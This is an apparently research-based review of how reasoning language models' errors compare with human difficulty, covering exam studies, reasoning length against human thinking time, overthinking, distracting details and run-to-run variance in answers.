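| Model C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| Model D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

With reasoning on, model C still does worse than students on about 67 of the 148 easy questions but on only 4 of the 78 hard ones. Model D does worse than students on about 30 easy questions and 47 hard ones. A person's sense of difficulty would be a much better guide to model D's weaknesses than to model C's, even though the two models have the same DRG.

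The metric can't tell them apart because it measures a change, while a user needs to know what is left after the change. If anything, a high DRG should make us suspect the opposite of what the researchers' interpretation implies, since a model that has fixed most of its errors on hard questions will have a larger share of its remaining errors on easy ones. The researchers' results also suggest this. Among 17 model families with a no-reasoning baseline for comparison, the correlation between DRG and the change in slope was −0.81. When DRG was higher, reasoning tended to flatten the line more, so the model's errors rose less steeply with human difficulty.

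A model can also do worse relative to students on easy questions than on hard ones, even if it fails both equally often. A model that failed every question 60% of the time, regardless of difficulty, would do worse than the students on every easy question and better on every hard one. Its shortfall share would be 1 in the easy tier and 0 in the hard tier, even though its error rate was the same in both.

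DRG is still informative about what reasoning does. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored 94.1% and 93.2% at their highest settings, but their DRG values were −4.0 and +18.0 percentage points, so reasoning had helped them on different parts of the exam. Across 22 model families, the correlation between DRG and the final score was only 0.34. DRG also hardly depended on how much reasoning a model did. Among families with several reasoning settings, the correlation between DRG at the lowest setting and DRG at the highest was 0.94. But for deciding which answers to check, the model's error rate in each tier with reasoning on would be more useful.

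### Students and models took different tests

The students' error rates come from a timed exam, which currently gives them 100 minutes for 30 questions. Some of the questions with the highest error rates are at the end of the exam, so those rates also include students who ran out of time. Since 2022, students have also chosen between probability and statistics, calculus, and geometry. An error rate of 60% in calculus covers only the students who chose calculus, who may be stronger or weaker than the rest. "Human difficulty" here therefore means difficulty for particular groups of teenagers under time pressure.

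The models also answered in a different format from the students. Of the 339 questions, 203 were originally multiple choice, and the researchers removed the options to stop models from guessing. Students could still guess, with a one in five chance of being right, which gave them an advantage on these questions. Most of these questions are in the easy and medium tiers, so the difference in format could exaggerate how often a model does worse than students on easy questions, the comparison on which the shortfall shares depend.

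However, the broad pattern doesn't depend on the change of format. On the 136 questions that were short-answer from the start, average accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in the easy tier, from 40% to 78% in the medium tier and from 26% to 59% in the hard tier. These numbers are close to those for the full set.

A more serious limitation is that "reasoning off" meant giving only the final answer, without any working. GPT-5.1 used an average of 13 tokens per question this way. Few people would use a model like this for mathematics. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.5 show its work but kept extended reasoning off, its score rose from 13.3% to 44.5%. A large part of its total gain therefore came from writing out any working, which an ordinary chatbot would do without being asked.

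The same instruction didn't turn reasoning off in GPT-OSS-120B, which still wrote about 1,800 tokens per question. It scored higher this way (74.9%) than when the researchers let it write more (67.6%). In eight of the 34 families, "on" and "off" were separately trained models, as with the Qwen pairs above. Comparisons of a single model at different settings, such as GPT-5.1's, come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning.

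### A new exam that no model had seen

The questions in the dataset are public, so they could have been in the models' training data. Park and colleagues found no sign that models did better on older exams than on those released after the models' training ended. They also argue that a model that had memorised the answers wouldn't score below 10% when asked for the answer alone. That is a good argument against memorised answers, but a model could have learned worked solutions that it reproduces only when allowed to write them out.

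A newly released exam provides a stronger test. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) transcribed all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release in November 2025 and ran 24 existing models on them. GPT-5 scored 82.6 out of 100 at its lowest reasoning setting and 100 at its highest. Memorised solutions therefore can't be the main reason reasoning models do so well on this kind of exam.

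Results on the new exam also suggest that difficulty has a similar effect on questions the models haven't seen. On average, the models scored between 93 and 97 on questions worth two or three points but 71 on those worth four. Official error rates weren't available yet, so Pyeon and colleagues measured difficulty by points, which the older exams showed to be a weak substitute. The average also includes some poor performers, and the drop must be smaller for the best models, which got nearly everything right.

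Another of their results affects how to interpret the errors in the larger dataset. Grok 4, from xAI, scored 97.8 when it received the Korean questions as text, but 52.2 when it received them as images of the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, did slightly better with images. Park and colleagues gave images to all the models that could accept them, so some of the failures they recorded may have been failures to read the page. Students rarely misread a printed formula, however hard the problem is. A model that often does will fail some questions that students find easy, even if it could have done the mathematics.

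## Human thinking time and the length of model reasoning

On the Korean exam, models wrote more on the questions that more students failed. There is also good evidence that reasoning models write more on problems that people take longer to think through. This does not show that models and people fail on the same problems, and the evidence on that question is weaker.

### Seconds and tokens

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces. They used tokens because, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the work a problem takes. An early version of the paper covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version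 covers seven.

| Task | What people and models had to do | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical arithmetic | Calculate with numbers written as digits | 84 |
| Verbal arithmetic | Calculate with numbers written as words | 84 |
| Syllogisms | Reason from premises such as "all A are B" | 32 |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine comparisons, such as who is taller than whom | 84 |
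| Intuitive reasoning | Draw physical and social conclusions from a short scene | 144 |
| ARC puzzles | Infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 400 |

The main model was DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the researchers compared the model's token count with the average time taken by the people who solved it. The correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on the task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), which later reused six of the tasks, gives the average as 0.57. At that level, human time accounts for about a third of the variation in token counts within a task.

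The researchers also averaged the times and token counts for each task and found a correlation of 0.97 between the averages, though this rests on only seven points. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both. The correlation shows that the kinds of problem that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens, but a user usually wants to know about one particular problem. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

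In a study of content moderation, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed 1,854 Americans pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, judged the same pairs. The choice was easy when one post contained a much more offensive word than the other. When the two were equally offensive, people took 31% longer and the models used 51% to 306% more tokens.

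For single decisions, the correlation between human response time and the number of tokens models used was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination of offensive terms in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging random groups of decisions didn't have this effect, so the increase came from grouping similar cases. Reading speed and distraction add noise to any one person's response time. But even if we could perfectly predict how hard a kind of case is, we might still know little about how hard a particular case is.

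Davidson's task has no right answers, so it provides no evidence about errors, but it shows that models trained mostly on problems with checkable answers also reason for longer about difficult questions of judgment.

### Shared errors in everyday explanations

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured both effort and errors in abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for something. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is the better explanation. Each of 120 participants answered 40 items.

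Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur used partial correlations to remove the effect of length. For the seven reasoning models, the partial correlation between tokens and human time ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. A single trace is noisy, and when Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at a setting that makes its output more varied, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

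People and the models also tended to miss the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time, about chance, on the items it got wrong. R1 missed only about 17 items, so the 47.8% figure is imprecise, but the gap is large and the other models showed the same tendency. When at least three-quarters of the models failed an item, people scored 48.7%.

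Some of these shared errors may be problems with the answer key. Crowd workers wrote the explanations, and an earlier language model was then used to select pairs that were hard to tell apart. That process could favour items where either explanation is defensible. If most people and most models choose the "wrong" explanation, a user might not consider that choice an error.

Arthur also ran GPT-OSS-20B at low and high effort, which allows a rough test of whether extra reasoning makes errors more predictable. The published percentages imply these counts:

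| Items | Wrong at low effort | Wrong at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest third for people (52) | 24 | 16 |
| Other two-thirds (108) | 4 | 6 |

At both effort settings, the model failed on about 5% of the items that people found easier and far more often on the hardest third. High effort removed a third of the errors on the hardest items but did not reduce the total on the rest. This made the model more accurate overall and lowered the share of its errors that fell on the hardest third from 86% to 73%. Its errors therefore followed human difficulty a little less closely, although the difference of two errors on the easier items could easily be chance.

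The evidence that training for reasoning produces the match with human effort is weaker. Arthur also tested V3, the ordinary language model from which DeepSeek built R1, and instructed it to think step by step. The partial correlation between output length and human time was 0.20 for V3 and 0.33 for R1, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.217). Arthur suggests that everyday stories are easy for an ordinary model and that harder problems would show a bigger gap between the two.

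Results on the ARC puzzles give some support for this. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between reasoning models' trace lengths and human times on these puzzles. For V3, the correlation was −0.05.

### Scrambled code and word puzzles

Programmers sometimes obfuscate code, rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is harder to read. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, took data from an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. Each of the 20 functions had five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with a scrambled order of execution, and one with both meaningless names and scrambled order. The researchers gave the same tasks to seven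 small models.

| Model | Trained for reasoning | Correlation with human accuracy | Model accuracy across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Yes | 0.47 | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | Yes | 0.37 | 52–64% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 0.36 | 33–45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 0.30 | 5–6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | No | 0.10 | 9–13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.08 | 12–23% |
| CodeLlama 7B | No | 0.02 | 10–13% |

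The four reasoning models tended to fail on the tasks that students failed, and the other three did not. The models come from different developers and differ in much more than their reasoning training, so this result may not be better evidence of that training's effect than Arthur's comparison of R1 and V3, even though it looks stronger.

As in the *Nature* study, a model's errors can follow human difficulty even if there is no level of difficulty at which it rarely errs. Phi-4 Mini is an extreme case, with the highest correlation in the table and very few right answers. Its accuracy was low partly because the figures average over many prompts, some of which told the models not to think or cut them off early. It scored zero when given only the request, but between 15% and 65% when given a worked example and told to trace the code line by line.

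The human data are also sparse. The published percentages imply about 120 student answers for each version of the code, or about six for each function. With so few answers, a task's measured difficulty depends heavily on which students attempted it, which probably lowers the correlations.

Expert students did better on code with misleading names than on the original code (56% compared with 40%), a pattern that no model reproduced. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts look past names to the structure of a program. The same caution applies here, because the 56% appears to be 15 right answers out of 27, and a gap of this size between such small groups could well be due to chance.

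The word-finding study from the first section has far better human data. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, with results from 10,000 players for each. Players make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. The correlation between how often people and models missed a word was 0.28 to 0.30 for most of the Qwen models, 0.41 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Squaring these correlations suggests that human difficulty leaves 82–92% of the variation unexplained, more than the 60–80% the paper reports.

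The word "data" shows the clearest mismatch. About 91% of players found it, though some used the game's optional hints, while the models missed it 94% of the time. That failure rate partly reflects the weak Qwen models, which made up 30 of the 39 model settings and found less than a quarter of all the words even at their best. But GPT-5-mini and Claude, the stronger models, must also have done badly. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, so the models had 195 chances to find it and succeeded about 12 times. Even if all 12 successes came from the nine settings of GPT-5-mini and Claude, those two models would still have missed the word in almost three-quarters of their 45 attempts. By comparison, GPT-5-mini at its highest setting missed only about a third of words overall.

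On the three tasks with right answers, the correlation between a single reasoning model's errors and people's errors was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. The correlations were highest for Arthur's everyday explanations, with 0.60 for Qwen3-32B. Human difficulty helps predict where these models fail, but it leaves most of the variation in their errors unexplained.

### Three objections and the replies

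In 2026, three letters criticised the paper by de Varda and colleagues, who replied to each. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange, in which Hu was one of the critics.

Marin Dujmović argued that similar behaviour in people and models doesn't show a similar mechanism, and compared the two to a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues accept that they haven't shown a shared mechanism. They think the match still needs explaining, and that two different systems may spend effort in similar ways because each has adapted to the structure of the same problems.

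A reliable pattern is useful for deciding when to check an answer, whatever its cause. But the cause matters when the problems change. If people and models reach their answers by different methods, a match on seven kinds of task may not hold on an eighth.

Hu objected that a reasoning trace may be a kind of performance. The text influences what the model writes next, but it may not accurately record the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be accurate for its length to reflect how demanding a problem is to solve. This seems right about length. A student might misdescribe in rough notes how they found an answer and still write more pages for a harder question.

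Ivan Vankov and colleagues raised the objection most relevant to errors. When they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that models may have learned to write more about certain kinds of question, and that the extra words may do little to solve them. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasons excessively about simple questions, although it uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

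De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length reflects what makes a problem complex. Hu and Wang tested the second claim on arithmetic with two GPT-OSS models. They compared addition with subtraction, problems without carrying with problems that needed it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit ones. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models produced more tokens for the harder version. Carrying slowed people down when the numbers were in digits but had no clear effect when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern, which a general tendency to produce long traces wouldn't easily explain.

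Hu and Wang also found that the correlation with human time was almost the same at low, medium and high effort. They interpret this as a sign that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems. However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces in their experiment, and practically not at all on arithmetic, so their correlation with human time would have stayed almost the same anyway.

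The same fact weakens the argument from Vankov and colleagues, who used one of the same models. Changing a setting that hardly lengthens the reasoning can't test whether longer reasoning would help. When the setting lengthens the reasoning a lot, accuracy can rise a lot too, as it did when GPT-5.1's reasoning more than tripled in length on the Korean exam.

Training seems able to weaken the link between the length of a model's reasoning and how difficult people find a problem. According to Hu and Wang, Hu and other colleagues found that the reasoning length of distilled models had an average correlation with human time of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they were trained to imitate. A distilled model can therefore produce long, careful-looking traces without making them longer for the problems people find harder.

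### Why similar effort can come with different errors

Suppose four problems take people 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, and a model spends 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens on them. The correlation is perfect, but the model could get all four right, all four wrong, or only the first wrong. The token counts show that the model reasons longer on problems that take people longer, but not whether that reasoning is enough to solve them.

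The first two possibilities occur in the data from de Varda and colleagues. The reasoning models made almost no mistakes in arithmetic, so there were too few errors to follow human difficulty, however closely the token counts did. On the ARC puzzles, R1 failed 237 of the 298 attempts that Wang could score, and QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400. Their traces still tended to be longer on the puzzles that took people longer. On the Korean exam, too, effort followed human difficulty more closely than failure did.

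Wang's reanalysis also compares successes and failures on the same problem, which removes the effect of some problems being harder than others. On the ARC puzzles, people who solved a puzzle spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed it, but the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones. The differences were in the same directions on the intuitive reasoning task, though the difference among people was not statistically significant.

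The human pattern probably arises because some people give up. Among failed attempts at the ARC puzzles, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. So some people stopped early, while others worked hard and still failed. A model that has learned to keep going as long as another step might help is less likely to stop early. Wang also found that the model's failed traces on these puzzles contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length.

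Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result compares different models on the same puzzle and can't show what one model would do on a second try. Results on the relational reasoning task were less clear. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. A difference between the groups appeared only in a joint analysis, and each model had made just five to eight errors.

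People sometimes give up on problems, which helps explain why a model's reasoning length can match human thinking time even when its errors don't match human errors. De Varda and colleagues used the times of people who had solved each problem, which is a sensible way to measure how much effort a solution takes but leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose a puzzle is so tedious that half of all people abandon it after a minute, while the rest solve it in ten. Its human error rate is 50%, and its average solution time is ten minutes. A model might also reason at great length about the puzzle, like the people who persisted, but get it right almost every time because tedium doesn't make it stop early.

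## Extra reasoning that turns right answers wrong

A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer may replace it with a wrong one, whereas people who give up on a problem miss the chance to solve it. Overthinking, or reasoning at length about a problem that needs little reasoning, always wastes computation but only sometimes causes errors. The difference matters to anyone who trusts models on easy questions, since those leave the most room for unnecessary reasoning.

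### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early detailed study of overthinking. When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total and solved the problem thirteen times. After its first answer, it then counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals, and got 5 every time. On average, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models did.

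To measure the waste, the researchers calculated what share of each response the model had written when it first reached the right answer. In this example, that is 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%. On elementary school word problems, the average was 42% for QwQ and 46% for DeepSeek-R1. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it was just over 50% for both. The models wrote more tokens on harder problems but more separate solutions on easier ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest.

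Most of this extra reasoning was unnecessary but didn't cause errors. In more than 92% of the responses that reached a right answer, the first solution was already right, so the later ones were rarely needed. They also did little to visibly reduce accuracy. QwQ got 96.9% of the elementary problems right with an average of 742 tokens, while an ordinary mathematics model from Alibaba got 96.3% with 213. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on shorter versions of its own solutions, it used 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH500 and stayed about as accurate.

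Still, reasoning has little room to improve accuracy on easy questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that didn't reason at length got between 81% and 97% of the easy questions right. If a model would answer 97% of questions correctly without a reasoning trace, adding one can fix at most the other 3%, but it could in principle turn any of the right answers wrong.

### Abandoning a correct answer

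To see whether a model had the right answer earlier and lost it, which final scores can't show, researchers cut its reasoning trace short at many points and make it answer from what it has written so far. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They collected 16 traces for each question and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 percentage points below the peak.

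| Test | Reasoning tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

The models wasted the most reasoning on MATH500, where good reasoning models score well above 90%, but they lost little accuracy there. They lost much more on the graduate science questions, which most people would expect to be hard. So on ordinary test questions, overthinking the easy ones seems mostly to waste a cautious user's time and money.

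The size of these losses is uncertain because the method picks the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering correctly from every point in a trace. With 16 answers at each of about thirty points, it will probably get around 12 right at one point by luck and 8 right at the end. The method would then record a loss of 25 percentage points, even though the model's chance of answering correctly never changed. This exaggerates losses most on questions where the model is unsure, so it may account for part of the gap between GPQA and MATH500.

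Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish "verbose" overthinking, which keeps the right answer, from "harmful" overthinking, which loses it. Alibaba's Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 55.8% of GPQA questions but had it at some point on 77.9%. Luck could also have raised the second figure, because GPQA questions have four options and the researchers checked for the right one after every step, with an average of 126 steps. On the AIME, Qwen3 reached the right answer and then lost it on a third of the problems. Luck can't easily explain that result, because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. However, the published AIME percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so they probably come from only 12 or 24 of the 30 problems.

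*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of extra reasoning turning a right answer wrong. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 220 to an AIME counting problem within 4,000 tokens. When allowed 8,000 tokens, it double-checked, suspected that it had overcounted, and changed its answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In another 16, it tried a second valid method but made a mistake carrying it out.

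The paper also reports that extra reasoning starts to do more harm than good at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. If so, reasoning for the same length on every problem would put the easy ones at greater risk. But some of the paper's numbers can't be right. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, it counts 79 right answers turning wrong and 24 wrong answers turning right on a set of 60 problems. That should have removed nearly all of the model's accuracy, yet the reported fall is 0.9 points. The examples are informative, but the thresholds need independent confirmation.

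Reasoning models also catch their mistakes by checking their answers, so the problem seems to be how they decide when to stop. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared right and wrong traces of similar length from a small model and found more repeated calculation and self-contradiction in the wrong ones. A model can also abandon a good approach before producing any answer. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that reasoning models switched approach more often in wrong responses and dropped promising lines of reasoning too early.

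A user can't predict this kind of error from the question. Reading the AIME problem wouldn't show them whether the model will stop at 220 or go on to 198, and reading the Korean exam question wouldn't show them that GPT-OSS-120B would answer correctly only when it didn't write out its working.

### Distraction by irrelevant numbers

Some questions contain a visible trap. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models: three of Anthropic's Claude models, three from OpenAI, two from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1.

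| Task | What could mislead the model | What happened as reasoning grew |
|---|---|---|
| Count two objects | Irrelevant probabilities and other numbers | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; OpenAI's models stayed above 95% |
| Count two objects | Irrelevant computer code | Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80%; OpenAI's o3 improved when told to reason longer |
| Count objects in a question that resembles a famous paradox | The resemblance | Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse |
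| Predict students' grades | Details that barely affect grades | Claude Opus 4 and two others got worse; one model improved |
| Solve logic-grid puzzles | Many linked clues, some irrelevant | Mixed when told to reason longer; lower accuracy in each model's longer unprompted attempts |

One of the counting questions, which the researchers gave to Claude Opus 4, begins by saying that you have a board game and a video game. It adds that there is a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% chance that they came from certain people. A friend thinks it very unlikely that you have more than 38 games and very likely that the number is divisible by 2. How many games do you have? With reasoning off, the model answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it went through these steps:

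1. It noted one board game and one video game, so there were at least two games.
2. It considered the plain reading, that there were exactly two.
3. It decided that figures as precise as 13% and 61% might be clues.
4. It looked for an even number below 38 that was related to them, and found 26, which is 13 × 2.
5. It came back to the plain reading and noted that two games satisfied every condition.
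6. It took the percentages and the word "calculate" as signs that the answer needed more than counting, and answered 26.

The model therefore reached the right answer twice and abandoned it both times. Multiplying the 13 from an import probability by the 2 from "divisible by 2" makes no sense, but it uses the numbers in the question and gives a result that fits the friend's opinions. Most numbers in schoolbook problems are there for a reason, so a model that has learned to use everything in the question will do well on those problems but badly on this one.

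The grade predictions went wrong in a similar way. One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 and reported nine hours of physical activity. The true grade was 7.3 out of 10. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short trace and 5 with a long one, as it gave increasing weight to exhaustion. Across all the students, study time correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73, but longer reasoning shifted the model's predictions towards sleep and stress. Showing the model examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this.

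These failures require a fairly specific kind of distraction. When Gema and colleagues filled the counting questions with remarks about philosophy or psychology, accuracy barely changed. It also didn't fall on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant but simple facts. Because the researchers searched for tasks that would cause these failures, we can't infer from their results how often ordinary questions would. They also didn't give the counting questions to people. Almost everyone would presumably find it easy to count two games, although the strange wording might make some suspect a trick.

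There is also some doubt about whether longer reasoning causes the errors. In one test, the researchers told the model how much to reason. In another, they let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from about 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. But an attempt may be long because the model has already made a mistake and keeps reasoning to try to correct it.

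The logic puzzles support that interpretation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did better on them when told to reason for longer, but without that instruction, their longer attempts were less accurate than their shorter ones. If length alone caused the errors, the instruction should have lowered accuracy too. A long trace can therefore signal a likely error even when asking for more reasoning improves accuracy. On the counting questions, however, the instruction made Claude models less accurate. This is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm, although the instruction may also act as a hint that the question is harder than it looks.

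### Needless machinery and missing information

A familiar-looking question can lead a model to solve the wrong problem. The birthday paradox is the well-known result that in a group of 23 people, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. Gema and colleagues wrote a question that mentions this probability for people "in a room" and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often recognised the paradox and applied the usual mathematics.

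Adding irrelevant sentences to these questions tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3. The researchers think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model was more likely to read the actual question. With the board game, by contrast, irrelevant text was the problem. A rule such as "keep the question short" would therefore help with the board game but could reduce accuracy on the paradox questions.

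Questions that leave out necessary information cause a different problem. Suppose someone asks how many apples Maria has left after giving away three, but doesn't say how many she started with. The right response is to point out the gap. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on such questions as on complete ones. They often identified the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without extended reasoning gave shorter responses and were better at identifying the missing information.

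A careful user could in principle anticipate all of these failures, because irrelevant numbers, a resemblance to a famous puzzle and a missing quantity are all visible in the question. But the user would need to know what tends to mislead a model, and could not predict the failures from how hard the question seems. Missing information is especially hard to anticipate, because a user who noticed the gap would usually have filled it in.

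### Red herrings in an economics exam

The counting questions are artificial, but irrelevant text may also damage answers to serious ones. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. A second version of each problem added a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looked relevant but did not change the solution. Akimitsu gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request for an explanation, and repeated each one five times, which produced 45,402 graded answers. Because the comparison was between two versions of the same problem, any difference in accuracy came from the added passage and not from the difficulty of the economics.

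The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The seventeen models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, and the five with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the two groups' losses in percentage points are statistically indistinguishable. As a share of their right answers without it, the reasoning models lost 17% and the others 31%. The reasoning models were still more accurate with the red herring than the others were without it.

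Each model had separately rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Extra reasoning did the most damage on the problems that the model itself had rated as easy.

| Model's own rating | Right without red herring | Right with red herring | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
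| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

Part of the pattern arises because a model can't lose a right answer to a problem it never solves. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest group but only 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu kept only the problems that a model solved at least half the time, the link between difficulty rating and damage shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant. The last column of the table adjusts for the difference in starting accuracy in another way, and it still shows larger losses on the problems rated easy.

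We shouldn't take this as evidence that models fail on what people find easy, because the ratings came from the models and no one measured how hard students found these problems. Li and colleagues showed that models are poor judges of human difficulty. The ratings didn't predict the models' own success well either, since accuracy on the original problems was about the same in the two easier groups. The result is more a reason to check a model's answer even when the model judges the problem to be easy. On average, the models rated the problems as slightly easier with the red herring than without it, though this could be chance (p = 0.071).

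The red herring also made no measurable difference to how many reasoning tokens the models used, so a user who watched for unusually long reasoning would miss the errors it caused.

### Errors that change from run to run

A model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, because it chooses each token partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, split errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that varies between attempts, called variance:

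error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models answer ten questions many times each, and every attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Model E always gets the same seven questions right and the same three wrong. Model F gets every question right in 70% of its attempts. Both have an error of 0.3. All of model E's error is bias. Model F's average score on each question is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of perfect, so its bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which brings the total to 0.3. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0% for model E and 70% for model F.

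The researchers measured incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. Incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning. Those questions might simply have been harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-usual attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

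On the programming tasks, where code either passes or fails each test, longer attempts failed about as often as shorter ones, but less consistently on the same tests. On multiple-choice questions, higher incoherence can also mean that the model picked different wrong options on different attempts, which doesn't matter to a user who only cares whether the answer is right.

Variance in a model's answers limits how well anyone can predict its errors. Someone who had studied model E could name the three questions it would get wrong, but for model F nobody could say more than that each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. The limit can also be severe when the risk varies between questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy questions, each with a 5% risk of error, and hard ones, each with a 40% risk. Even someone who knew these risks exactly would find a correlation of only about 0.42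 between them and the errors in a single run. Some of the weak correlations between human difficulty and model errors in earlier sections may therefore come from chance in the models' answers rather than from people misjudging which questions are hard for models.

Human judgements of difficulty seem to miss something that makes models reason for longer on these science questions. GPQA comes with difficulty labels from people, and the models reasoned for about the same length on average in the three hardest categories. Yet different models tended to write long traces on the same questions.

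Asking the same question again is a simple remedy for variance, but not for bias. If model F answers each question twice, it will be right both times on 49% of questions, wrong both times on 9%, and right only once on 42%. A second run would therefore expose at least 70% of the first run's errors by giving a different answer. Model E would repeat its mistakes. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same.

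Raising the reasoning budget had a much smaller effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As with the logic puzzles, the results of giving a model a larger budget differed from the results on attempts that happened to run long.

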